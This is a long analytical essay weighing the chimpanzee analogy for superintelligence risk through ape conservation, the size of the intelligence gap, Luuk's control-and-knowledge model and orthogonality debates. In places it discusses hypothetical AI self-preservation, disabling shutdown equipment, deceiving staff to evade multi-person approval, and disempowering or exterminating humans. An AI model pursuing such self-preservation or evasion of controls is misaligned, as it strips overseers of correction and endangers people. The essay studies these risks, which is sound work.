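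Chimpanzee populations recover slowly from losses. A female typically waits about five to seven years between births if the earlier infant survives, and only a third of infants survive infancy. Even modest hunting can therefore wipe out a local population. Price observes that other animals, such as rats and cockroaches, may benefit from human success. Nobody wants them to, but they breed quickly and can live on what people throw away. A dominant species' indifference can thus help some animals even when it is disastrous for others. Humans breed slowly, as chimpanzees do, but can live in far more places and on far more kinds of food.

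Price and Tallinn's explanation fits some of these causes better than others. Nobody clears a forest to harm chimpanzees, and many chimpanzees die in snares that hunters set for other animals. But a hunter who shoots a chimpanzee wants its meat, and that motive is neither indifference nor hostility. A machine would have no use for human meat, so one of the main causes of the chimpanzee's decline has no obvious parallel for humans. Habitat loss carries over more easily, since machines might use the land and energy that people live on. Farmers also sometimes poison chimpanzees that raid crops, and this carries over more easily too, because a stronger party may attack a weaker one that interferes with its plans, even if it had no prior wish to harm it.

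### What protection has achieved

The law in every country where chimpanzees live forbids killing, capturing or trading in them. People therefore give chimpanzees some weight, which makes premise 3 harder to accept. Mongabay's *10 year plan hopes to give western chimpanzees a fighting chance* (2020) reports that the IUCN released a ten-year plan for western chimpanzees that year. The plan's nine strategies include better legal protection and considering the animals in government land-use planning. Some communities do not need a law to leave chimpanzees alone. Smithsonian Magazine's *Western chimpanzees have declined 80 percent over past 25 years* mentions a taboo on hunting them in parts of Senegal.

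Laboratories have also largely stopped using chimpanzees. The European Union banned nearly all experiments on great apes in 2010, and the US National Institutes of Health announced in 2015 that it would no longer support biomedical research on chimpanzees. Moral concern clearly mattered, but by 2015 acting on it meant giving up little useful research, because an expert committee had concluded in 2011 that most of the American research was unnecessary.

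Protecting wild chimpanzees costs more, and people have done less of it. National protected areas cover only 17 per cent of the western subspecies' range, according to *Concerted conservation actions to support chimpanzee cultures*. *Illegal Hunting and Chimpanzee Distribution in the Seringbara Region* reports that more than 10 per cent of western chimpanzees live in areas that governments have set aside for large infrastructure projects. Local taboos can stop people from hunting chimpanzees, but they don't stop ministries from granting mining concessions.

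Sanctuaries in the countries where chimpanzees live house nearly 1,000 confiscated animals, roughly one for every 400 in the wild. They care well for individuals, but their growth is an ambiguous sign. *Tracing the origins of rescued chimpanzees reveals widespread chimpanzee hunting in Cameroon* (2010) reports that the number of chimpanzees in African refuges rose markedly over the preceding decade. Hunters killed the mothers of many of these animals, so fuller sanctuaries can reflect more hunting as well as more rescues.

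A species can evidently decline even when most of the dominant species would prefer it to survive. Hunters, farmers, mining companies and governments make separate decisions, and those who want to save chimpanzees cannot control the rest. "The dominant party" in premise 2 is in this case many groups with conflicting aims. A world with many competing AI systems might be similar, and people could lose out even if several of the systems valued them. A single superintelligence in firm control could enforce its own rules, so it could protect people far better than humans have protected chimpanzees, provided it gave human lives substantial weight. If it gave them none, there would be no sympathetic faction within the dominant party to object.

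### Gorillas, dogs and chickens

Mountain gorillas show that a species can recover under human power even after humans nearly destroyed it. In the early 1980s, surveys found only about 250 in the Virunga mountains, where Rwanda, Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo meet. *Ape Population Abundance Estimates* (2024) uses surveys from 2015 and 2016 to put the Virunga population between 501 and 1,000, and lists it as growing. Another 301 to 500 gorillas live in Bwindi, a separate forest in Uganda. Rangers follow many of the groups every day, vets treat injured animals, and tourists' fees help pay for this work.

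Recovery did not give the gorillas any power. People still decide where the park ends, how many visitors may come and whether to keep paying the rangers. Humans in a similar position would be safe only as long as the machines remained interested in them. The gorillas' recovery is also unusual. Eastern gorillas, the species to which mountain gorillas belong, declined by more than 70 per cent over 20 years, according to *Human-Borne Pathogens*. Most ape populations are shrinking or too poorly studied to show a trend. Guarding a thousand animals in two forests is also much easier than guarding several hundred thousand across a continent.

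It also helped the gorillas that their decline took decades, long enough for people to notice it, change their attitudes and pay for protection before the last ones died. A superintelligence might likewise come to value humans more than it did at first, but that would help only if enough people were still alive by then.

The relationship between humans and dogs looks much better for the weaker side. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* discusses Bostrom's fable about sparrows that hope to raise an owl as their servant, which presumably ends badly for them. It responds that many other pairs of species could be used for comparison. One possibility it discusses is mutualism, in which each side provides something the other values. Dogs guarded, herded and hunted for people and kept them company, and people fed them in return. There are now hundreds of millions of dogs, many times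 the number of wild wolves.

But people also decided which dogs would breed. Over thousands of years this changed dogs' temperaments as well as their bodies, and most dogs are now far more attached to people than wolves are. Pugs and bulldogs often struggle to breathe because people bred them for flat faces. A superintelligence that enjoyed human company might treat us affectionately and still breed or edit us into something that suited it better. Our descendants might be content with this, but we could reasonably object to it now.

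Mutualism also depends on each side continuing to need the other. Horses thrived in their partnership with people until tractors and lorries could do their work. Then their numbers in rich countries fell steeply. A superintelligence that could outperform humans at every useful task would have little practical reason to keep them. Dogs remain common largely because people love them, which suggests that affection would protect humans more dependably than their work would.

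Chickens show why a species' numbers are a poor measure of how well it is doing. They descend from a jungle bird of southern Asia, and more than 20 billion are alive at any time, which makes them one of the most successful birds ever by a purely biological standard. People slaughter over 70 billion a year. Most of those raised for meat live indoors in crowded sheds and die at about six weeks old, and breeders have made them grow so fast that many have trouble walking. Farmers profit from feeding chickens and protecting them from foxes, so they have no reason to let the species die out, but they have little reason to give the birds good lives.

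In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge wrote that physical extinction might not be the scariest possibility, and asked readers to think of the different ways people relate to animals. He thought some of the cruder physical abuses were implausible in a world run by machines. A superintelligence would have a reason to farm humans only if it wanted something from them, or from minds like theirs, and could get it without making those minds happy.

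## Whether the gap in ability would be as large

The chimpanzee argument assumes that a superintelligence would leave people about as far behind as people have left chimpanzees, which cannot understand the political decisions that determine whether their forest is cut down. Several critics doubt the gap would be that large, because they think the difference between humans and chimpanzees came from a change that can happen only once.

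### From nothing to something

The philosopher Magnus Vinding makes this case most fully in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020). He accepts that humans, with brains about three times as large, beat chimpanzees at many mental tasks. But he puts more weight on the facts that humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate closely within their groups. Over thousands of years, these traits gave people symbolic language and cumulative technology, both of which chimpanzees lack. Symbolic language lets any educated person learn something about the history of life or the limits of space travel. Technology is cumulative in humans because they keep improving on their ancestors' inventions, which chimpanzees don't do with the sticks and stones they use.

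Vinding calls each of these a zero-to-one difference. People went from having no physics to predicting the motions of the planets, and a superintelligence could only improve those predictions a little. It could harvest more energy and store more knowledge than people do, but people already do both. Vinding concludes that we would understand a future intelligence better than chimpanzees understand us. He quotes the writer Ramez Naam, who imagines a computer built around a star. We could still calculate how much computing such a machine could do, and we know that its signals to other stars could not travel faster than light.

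Nobody can acquire language for the first time twice, but language and technology may not have been the last such steps. A chimpanzee could not have named symbolic language as an ability it lacked, and we might also lack an ability we cannot name. But nobody has described such an ability, so there is little evidence for it besides this analogy. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* treats the question as open. Intelligence seems to have brought control only to the species on our side of one gap in ability, and there may or may not be a second gap above us.

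Ngo's "second species" argument is a version of the same worry, but he also gives a reason not to infer too much from the leap from chimpanzees to humans. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he claims that chimpanzees fall so far short of us mainly because evolution did not direct their general intelligence towards learning economically valuable skills. AI developers do train their systems for valuable work, so those systems may acquire such skills gradually as they become more intelligent, without a sudden jump.

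### What people could understand

The physicist David Deutsch makes the stronger claim that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality might be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He argues that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper did before. If we lack something no machine could supply, part of the world is inexplicable to us, and he thinks believing in such a realm amounts to believing in the supernatural.

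Deutsch (2019) argues in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that people could think anything a machine could think. Any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can carry out the computations of any other, given enough time and memory. Deutsch regards the brain as a universal computer and thinking as a form of computation. He adds that better hardware would not leave people behind, because the same technology would speed up human thought.

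But carrying out a computation is different from understanding it. A person with a rulebook and unlimited paper could work through every step of a chess program without learning why the winning move was good. Deutsch can answer that he means explanation, not calculation, but then the universality of computers no longer proves his claim, and he needs separate evidence that human minds have no limits. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the interviewer asked him about people who cannot do certain tasks, let alone explain quantum computing. Deutsch replied that a difficulty affecting 24 per cent of the population must lie in the software of their minds, not the hardware, though it is hard to see what observation could count against that reply.

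Deutsch's claim, even if correct, is about what people could eventually understand. Someone who needs ten years of study to understand a machine's plan has little protection if the plan takes a month to carry out. Deutsch expects technology to close the gap in speed, and gives writing as an early example of technology that assists thought. But writing extended people's memories without making their brains faster.

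### Small differences and large advantages

A gap much narrower than the one between chimpanzees and humans could still determine who wins. Vinding's chess example shows this, although he uses it to argue that human abilities vary more widely than people suppose. The difference between two chess players' Elo ratings predicts their results. Beginners start at about 300, and the human record is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating a novice to beating the world champion in 1997. Vinding cites estimates that the best possible machine would be rated about 3,600, much closer to Carlsen than Carlsen is to a beginner.

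The gap between Carlsen and the best possible chess machine is small on Vinding's scale, which is evidence against the popular picture of a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, with AI far above them both. Yet the gap is still 718 rating points, so Carlsen could expect to lose almost every game and score less than 2 per cent. Chess is also a closed game with a limit on how well anyone can play, and nobody knows whether science or persuasion has a limit so close to the best human performance.

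The history of early humans further complicates the link between intelligence and power. In his book *Better without AI*, quoted in the discussion under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the writer David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that greatly increased human power began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and he thinks a rise in innate intelligence almost certainly did not cause the industrial revolution.

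Chapman probably underrates early humans. Deutsch believes their culture, although crude, soon made them the top predator. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), explains that humans have much smaller stomachs than expected for primates of their size, because cooking does part of the work of digestion. If cooking changed human anatomy, people must have handed down the use of fire for a very long time. Still, Chapman's main point does not depend on when culture began to matter, because human power has grown enormously over the past few thousand years while human brains have changed very little.

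That fact weakens the simple version of the chimpanzee argument, in which a better brain brings power by itself, but it also gives pessimists a better version. If the same kind of brain could take people from campfires to nuclear weapons, machines might surpass us in power without having any thought that a human could not have. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the Spanish conquistadors, who dominated people with similar brains through fairly small advantages in technology and planning. The Spanish also benefited from smallpox and local allies, so the example shows less about planning than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest, but it does show that one group can overpower another of the same species.

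### Many fast copies

Speed is the most obvious advantage machines could have. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a transistor can switch billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire only about a hundred times. If it took a thousand switches to match one firing, a machine switching a billion times a second would be 10,000 times as fast. This calculation is a poor forecast of how fast a whole mind would run, because a brain uses billions of neurons at once, while a computer has to share its hardware among all the operations that replace them. But a much smaller advantage would still matter.

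Suppose a company runs 100,000 copies of a system that is no more gifted than a good human engineer but thinks 50 times as fast. The engineer works about 2,000 hours a year, but a copy can work all 8,760, so each copy does about 219 years of human work in a year, and all of them together do about 22 million. That is roughly twice what the world's full-time researchers do, if there are about ten million of them. Speed would also matter in a dispute. If a government took a month to agree on a response, every copy would have had the equivalent of more than four years to plan.

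Foresight Institute's *More thoughts on the Singularity Summit* treats human societies as proof that superintelligence is possible, because a society can do things that none of its members could do alone. On that view, a thousand copies of human brains running together on fast computers would already be a superintelligence.

Machines could also pass on what they learn more easily than people can. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, and some of what the expert knows dies with her. *Limits to Learning* describes cultural evolution as ordinary learning plus copying between individuals, so that a person's death no longer destroys everything she had learned. A program can be copied exactly, so if one copy learned to design a better battery, the company running the program could replace all the other copies with that one within minutes. Combining what two copies had learned separately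 would be harder, because the changes made as one learned chemistry might interfere with those made as the other learned law.

The company would soon run into physical limits. Deutsch points out that a running copy needs hardware, so an AI that copies itself has to share its possessions with the copy. Running another 100,000 copies on the same computers would halve the speed of every copy. If each copy used 10 kilowatts, an invented figure, the original 100,000 would need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. A million copies would need ten reactors, plus chips from factories that take years to build. The copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, and an error they all shared would be harder to catch than an error by one of 100,000 different people.

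Experiments would also limit the copies, as Amodei expects in biology. If a project takes 60 weeks of thinking and 40 weeks of waiting for experiments, thinking 50 times as fast would shorten it from 100 weeks to about 41. More copies could run more experiments at the same time, but only if the company had more laboratories. The copies would do best at work that needs only a computer, such as writing software or looking for weaknesses in it.

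### Intelligence, knowledge and control

None of these advantages is the same as power over people. A highly intelligent prisoner, for example, may have less influence over events than a less intelligent official who controls a budget. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) object to treating AI as a separate species. According to a summary of the paper, they attribute human power to tools instead of raw intelligence, and distinguish a system's capabilities from its power.

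Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, works this distinction out in detail. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, separates intelligence, which he defines as skill at choosing hypotheses that turn out to be right, from knowledge and from control, the set of actions a system can carry out. He then asks what would allow a superintelligence to cause a catastrophe within minutes or a couple of weeks. His conditions amount to this chain:

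1. A superintelligent system exists.
2. It already has the knowledge it needs, or can acquire it quickly.
3. It can quickly turn that knowledge into control over something dangerous enough.
4. The knowledge and control together are sufficient to cause a catastrophe.
5. The system, or someone using it, quickly puts them to that use.

A large gap in intelligence would not guarantee an equally large gap in ability. Luuk gives the example of Archimedes, who could not have discovered relativity, however clever he was, because he lacked the next two thousand years of mathematics and measurement. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. A superintelligence that needed a new physical technology would also have to wait for experiments.

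Luuk also built a simulation in which agents make discoveries by testing hypotheses. An agent of intelligence β picks a productive hypothesis with probability β, and otherwise picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r are productive, so its chance of success on each test is β + (1 − β)r. If half the hypotheses are productive, a superintelligent agent (β = 0.9) has a 0.95 chance and an ordinary one (β = 0.1) has a 0.55 chance, so the first is only 1.7 times as fast. If one in a hundred is productive, the chances are 0.901 and 0.109, and the first is 8.3 times as fast. The ratio cannot exceed 9 (0.9 ÷ 0.1), however rare productive hypotheses are. In the simulated physical world, where each test took a hundred times as long as in the digital one, even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital world.

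The limit of nine is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on the two values of β that Luuk chose. If people scored 0.001 on the same scale, the limit would be 900, and the model gives no basis for deciding where people belong. Luuk's agents also cannot invent a quicker test, which is one of the first things an intelligent researcher would try, and the simulation does not represent discovery by reasoning alone. The more secure finding is that a delay outside an agent's control slows a fast agent proportionally more than a slow one. When Luuk added compulsory authorisation to some steps in the digital world, the superintelligent agent's advantage over the ordinary one fell from 8.6 times to 2.8.

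He acknowledges that his argument is weakest where everything happens inside computers. A system can test an attack on software as fast as the software runs, and if stolen passwords give it control of a bank's transfers or a company's servers, it may act before anyone notices. He therefore recommends physical keys and approval by several people, so that a machine that deceived one employee would still have to deceive several others through separate channels. These safeguards work only as long as organisations keep them, and Luuk expects commercial pressure to erode them because they slow down useful work.

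AI work in mathematics bears on only part of the chain. Luuk calls mathematics the uncontroversial exception to his claim that knowledge requires experiments, because reasoning alone can prove a theorem. Success in mathematics is good evidence that a machine can produce new knowledge, but proving theorems does not give a machine control of physical systems such as power stations, and the skill may not carry over to fields that depend on experiments. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic suggests that machines can accelerate research without surpassing people at all of it, but it provides little evidence about how large the eventual gap will be or whether the same machines could take control of anything.

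Greater intelligence does not guarantee victory in a direct conflict. One participant in the discussion of *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives the example of chicken, the game in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can beat a cleverer opponent, who now has to swerve or crash. People might deter a superintelligence similarly, for instance with equipment that automatically cuts its power if it breaks certain rules. But the machine could make commitments too, and it might find a way to disable the equipment first.

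### If the gap is smaller

If the gap were smaller, people would start out able to inspect the machines and decide how many to build and what to connect them to. A smaller gap also weakens the argument for expecting sudden extinction, at least where the machines would need physical inventions that nobody has yet made or tested.

The argument that machines could disempower humanity holds up better. It requires only that machines become able to prevail when their aims conflict with ours, and machines with minds much like our own could do that through numbers, speed and access. They could also take longer than a fortnight. Luuk's chain describes a fast catastrophe, so breaking one of its links may only slow the process. A company that profits from running 100,000 copies has a reason to run a million and let them make more of its decisions, and its competitors have a reason to do the same. After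 some decades, people might be unable to run farms, banks or armies without the machines, even though they had understood and approved every step.

The chimpanzee argument is then a warning about what could happen under certain conditions, some of which people can influence. It gives no reason to think the outcome is inevitable. If people did lose control in this gradual way, how well they lived afterwards would depend largely on the machines' goals.

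## Whether a more intelligent mind would be more benevolent

Many people expect a superintelligence to have good goals simply because it would be so intelligent. The AI researcher Craig Kaplan took this view in a 2026 debate with Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, saying that entities become more thoughtful as they get smarter, and that people who see a nice flower don't wipe out all the flowers just because they can. But people do clear meadows to build car parks. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe the link between better performance and better morals as an unspoken assumption. The assumption could be that intelligence guarantees benevolence, or only that it makes benevolence more likely.

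### Possible goals and likely goals

According to the orthogonality thesis, greater intelligence does not guarantee benevolence. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that an agent could in principle have more or less any final goal, however intelligent it was. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake rather than as a means to something else. By intelligence, Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The same skill can serve very different ends. For example, an army officer who understands roads and fuel can use that knowledge to deliver vaccines or to supply an invasion. In Bostrom's examples, a machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or about making as many paperclips as possible.

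The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers build good values into its meaning. He uses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache next Wednesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning.

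Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General purpose intelligence*. He argues that if people can build human-level machines, they can build them with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of superintelligence. Suppose someone builds a machine that only answers questions, and asks it how to make the most paperclips. If its answers are good, a second machine could carry them out, and the pair would pursue the goal of making paperclips intelligently. Anyone who rejects the thesis has to explain why nobody could build the question-answering machine.

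These arguments don't tell us which goals machines are likely to have. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that people slide between three claims:

1. A superintelligence could have almost any goal, so nobody should assume that it will be benign.
2. There is a substantial chance that its goals will be bad for people.
3. Intelligence and goals are almost unrelated, and few possible goals are compatible with human life, so disaster is nearly certain.

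Bostrom's and Armstrong's arguments support only the first claim. In the post's poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 readers chose the answer that intelligence and goals have at most an extremely weak relationship. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. These samples are too small to show how common the confusion is, but they suggest it exists.

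The third claim treats a machine's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Almost every possible string of letters is nonsense, yet most printed books make sense because their authors chose the letters. Developers similarly choose what to build, and nearly all want machines that people can live with. The post also suggests that a machine might be unable to model social behaviour well without acquiring some real sense of social responsibility.

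Bostrom thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with humanlike values. This claim is also about likelihood, and he made it before developers began training their leading systems on vast amounts of human writing. He also warned that even if people knew how to build a superintelligence, making it respect them might not be easy.

### Kant's reply

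The philosophical dispute behind the thesis long predates computers. David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes a child is drowning will jump in only if he also wants something, such as for the child to live. If Hume was right, a machine could know every fact about human suffering and not care. Immanuel Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral. Chalmers writes that if intelligence brings rationality and rationality brings morality, an intelligence explosion would lead to "a morality explosion along with it".

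Chalmers leans towards Hume but isn't certain. He points out that Kant may have meant a special kind of rationality, which already includes morality and need not come with skill at planning. Intelligence might also influence a machine's values without making them more moral.

For rationality alone to make a mind benevolent, it would have to rule out every terrible goal. Kant's best-known argument uses consistency to rule out some kinds of cheating, but it does not go that far. He condemned a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the man can succeed only by making an exception of himself. But a machine that wanted paperclips could consistently want everyone else to make paperclips too. Kant also held that we must never treat rational beings merely as means. That principle would protect people, but it needs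 a separate defence, and philosophers still disagree about whether he gave it one.

A Kantian superintelligence would also be harder to direct. Chalmers notes that it might reject the values its makers gave it because it considered them irrational. This would be good if the makers had been careless or cruel, but it would mean that people could not settle a machine's values in advance.

### Two kinds of intelligence

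Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, make a related objection without relying on Kant. They reconstruct the usual argument for existential risk as having two premises, that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and that the orthogonality thesis is true. They accept both, but think each is true of a different kind of intelligence. In their view, a machine would need general intelligence like ours to escape human control, and that includes the ability to think about which goals are worth having. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goal one has been given. A program that plays Go better than any human has a lot of instrumental intelligence, but it isn't a threat because it can't consider anything outside the game.

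Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program, "AlphaGo+++". Pessimists expect such a system to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To have these thoughts, it would have to consider the world beyond the game. Müller and Cannon ask why it would not then also think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

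The mathematician Olle Häggström answers that the machine could have this thought and reject it. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he points out that a more intelligent agent is less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because intelligence helps us avoid false beliefs as well as find true ones. The machine will correctly conclude that killing everyone is not bad if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". If the word means "causes more suffering", the machine may agree that killing everyone is bad and do it anyway, just as a con artist can understand honesty well enough to predict what honest people will do without being honest.

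Häggström also explains why such a machine would rarely change its final goal. Suppose a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It can compare the two goals only by how many paperclips each would lead to, and keeping its present goal will nearly always lead to more. It might switch if that meant more paperclips, for example if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it switched, and offered a huge number of them in return.

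This answer is good for a machine with a single fixed goal, but future machines may not have one. People often revise their goals because they have several that conflict, as when a father who has worked too much decides that his children matter more. A machine with many vague values might also revise them. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that reflective machines could settle on one of a moderate number of goals, depending on where they started. Reflection might then make a fairly kind machine kinder, or lead it to decide that its kindness was a mistake.

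Häggström thinks intelligence would guarantee moral behaviour only if three things were true: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and any such agent that knew it would act on it. Philosophers dispute all three. If, for illustration, each had an even chance of being true and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight. Häggström is sceptical but concedes that his case for stable goals would mostly fail if all three were true. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, argues that even an objective morality with the power to motivate those who grasp it would not make every superintelligence moral. One reason, Bostrom suggests, is that a machine might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully.

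Müller and Cannon accept that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if it were badly designed or badly used, and they don't conclude that AI is safe. They also acknowledge that they may be wrong about the larger argument.

Intelligence might still make good values more likely. Dung presents the argument that people who reason and learn better should also be better at moral reasoning. He cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few of the great scientists and intellectuals of the twentieth century supported the Nazis. This is weak evidence. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were enthusiastic Nazis, and nearly half of Germany's doctors joined the party. Many other leading scientists were Jewish or had Jewish relatives, so they did not need unusual moral insight to oppose Hitler. Even if the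 pattern is real, it may not extend to machines. Scientists have the same capacity for sympathy as other people, and intelligence may have helped them apply it more consistently, but a machine might have no sympathy.

### Machines that see people as their ancestors

*Are We Their Chimps?*, which appeared on the forum LessWrong in 2025, gives a hopeful reading of the chimpanzee comparison. Its author works on frontier AI but has no higher education in machine learning or philosophy. *Are We Their Chimps?* is an informal argument, and it runs roughly as follows:

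1. AI systems will become far more capable as developers give them more computing power and data.
2. A sufficiently capable system with a very broad knowledge of the world will identify with humans, because it will recognise them as its precursors and share memories with them through conversations.
3. Intelligent systems tend to preserve themselves.
4. A system that identifies with humans will therefore preserve them too.

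The author lists eight factors that designers would have to get right for this to happen, including a close link between the machine's identity and ours. The author's example of a capable mind that cared about its evolutionary relatives is Jane Goodall, who studied wild chimpanzees in Tanzania from 1960 and campaigned for them for decades.

Goodall shows that such a mind is possible, but one commenter doubted that her intelligence explained her concern, since top mathematicians do not consistently become conservationists. She had also loved animals since childhood, long before she became an expert on chimpanzees. The author replied that people have limited attention and must choose what to care about, whereas a superintelligence could care about much more. That might remove one obstacle, but even a machine that attended closely to everyone's interests would find that some conflict, since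 it could not use the same hillside as both a forest and a mine.

Another commenter made the most damaging reply, that people care much more about other things than about chimpanzees and would happily sacrifice the animals' welfare, numbers and freedom for those things. Most people in rich countries have known for generations that chimpanzees are their relatives, yet chimpanzee numbers have kept falling. If a superintelligence felt about us as we feel about chimpanzees, a few machines might devote themselves to our welfare while the rest pursued other goals at our expense.

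The step from self-preservation to preserving humans is also weak. In Bostrom's account, an intelligent agent would usually protect itself because it can do more for its goals by continuing to exist. It therefore has reason to protect whatever will carry out those goals, which for software might be a copy on another computer. This gives it no reason to protect its ancestors. A machine might recognise that humans created it and still consider them replaceable. Earlier AI models would arguably be closer ancestors than humans, and one commenter suggested that those models, not humans, correspond to the chimpanzees in this comparison.

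Identifying with humans might not be enough to make a machine benevolent, since murderers usually know that their victims are human. Another commenter argued that identification is also unnecessary, because a machine could see people as entirely separate from itself and still value them. If so, developers should try to create that concern directly instead of hoping that a sense of kinship will produce it.

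### What would make a machine care like a mother

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed in 2025 that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts. He argued that a baby controlling its mother is the only good model we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. A baby's crying can get its mother out of bed several times a night, and she usually doesn't want to lose the instinct that makes her respond.

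*Are We Their Chimps?* presents Hinton's idea as similar to its own, but the two depend on different relationships. Hinton wants the machine to be the mother, whereas the post expresses the hope that it will care for the species that came before it. One commenter assumed that humans would be the mother in Hinton's comparison, since we are making the machines. Children often love their parents, but few give them the constant care that a mother gives a baby.

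Maternal care is also poor evidence that intelligence produces kindness. Natural selection favoured it because neglected young were less likely to survive and reproduce. A female rat that has never given birth will usually avoid pups at first, but researchers can make her care for them by giving her the right hormones. This makes her more caring without making her more intelligent, which supports the orthogonality thesis. It is also encouraging, because it means that care can come from a fairly simple mechanism. A machine has neither hormones nor an evolutionary history of raising young, so developers would have to create care in some other way.

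In an interview quoted by a commenter on *Are We Their Chimps?*, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever suggests that people feel empathy because they model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves, since this is the most efficient way to do it. If so, a machine might develop concern for other minds as it learned to predict them. But it is possible to predict feelings without caring about them, as a bully does when working out what will hurt someone.

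Even if a machine could be given a mother's instinct to care for people, that instinct would have drawbacks. Mothers tend to put their own children ahead of other people's, so a machine might favour one country's citizens or one company's customers. The instinct can also respond to the wrong thing. A reed warbler will feed a cuckoo chick because the chick's open mouth and begging calls trigger the same response as its own young. Mothers also make most decisions for a baby, even when the baby objects. Children eventually grow up and make their own decisions, but the machine might keep making decisions for people permanently.

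### Whether knowledge has widened human concern

If understanding the world tends to make minds kinder, human history should show signs of it. In an essay for the University of Cambridge, Price and Vold count it as progress that people have given up the freedom to keep slaves and to put children to work in factories. The treatment of animals is a better test, because animals cannot demand anything from us. Enslaved people rebelled, escaped and argued their own case, so abolition came partly from their efforts as well as from a change of heart among others. Under a superintelligence, people might have as little power to make demands as animals have now.

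Concern for animals has widened. The British Parliament passed a law against cruelty to cattle in 1822, and in 2012 the European Union banned the barren cages in which most of its laying hens had once lived. New knowledge has sometimes helped directly. In 2021, researchers reviewed more than 300 scientific studies and concluded that octopuses, crabs and lobsters can probably feel pain. Britain included these animals in a law on animal sentience the following year, but the law did not stop restaurants from boiling lobsters alive.

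Factory farming grew over the same period. World meat production rose about fivefold between 1961 and the early 2020s, while the human population grew from about three billion to eight billion. Science made much of this possible. In the 1920s, research on vitamin D helped doctors prevent rickets in children and allowed farmers to keep chickens indoors all year. Later advances in breeding and medicine made large, crowded sheds more profitable. Meanwhile, biologists were learning much more about what animals can feel.

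People have therefore come to care about more kinds of animals while harming far more of them. An optimist can reply that concern takes time to change behaviour, and that most people would accept a humane substitute for meat if it were equally cheap and tasty. A superintelligence might have the resources for kindness that people find expensive. Still, this history suggests that knowledge makes minds better at getting what they already want, and that it leads to kindness only if they value kindness enough to give up other things for it. Human brains have hardly changed since 1822, so we also cannot learn from this history what greater innate intelligence would do.

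### A moral machine that does not favour humans

Because people treat one another and other animals so badly, Price and Vold want machines to be better than us ethically as well as intellectually. But they warn that a machine with higher standards might stop people from favouring their own group, and might do so skilfully enough that nobody noticed the restrictions. People would then live in what they call "a well-curated moral zoo". If the machine also gave full weight to the suffering of chickens, it might close chicken farms whether or not voters agreed. People might resent having had no say, even though the world as a whole could be much better.

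Sutskever expects that an AI that cares about all sentient life will be easier to build than one that cares about human life alone. Chalmers, however, thinks that if a superintelligence valued human existence only as part of all conscious or intelligent life, our chances of survival would be "at best unclear". Humans would be a tiny minority if the machines could feel and existed in large numbers.

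In an extreme case, a machine could kill everyone because it was moral. Suppose that hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so that the right action is always the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Häggström recounts Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence would then have reason to turn as much matter as possible into "hedonium", the arrangement of matter that produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very inefficient by that standard, so the machine would turn them into hedonium too. Müller and Cannon also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not advocate it and note that it might not harm anyone, for instance if people stopped having children.

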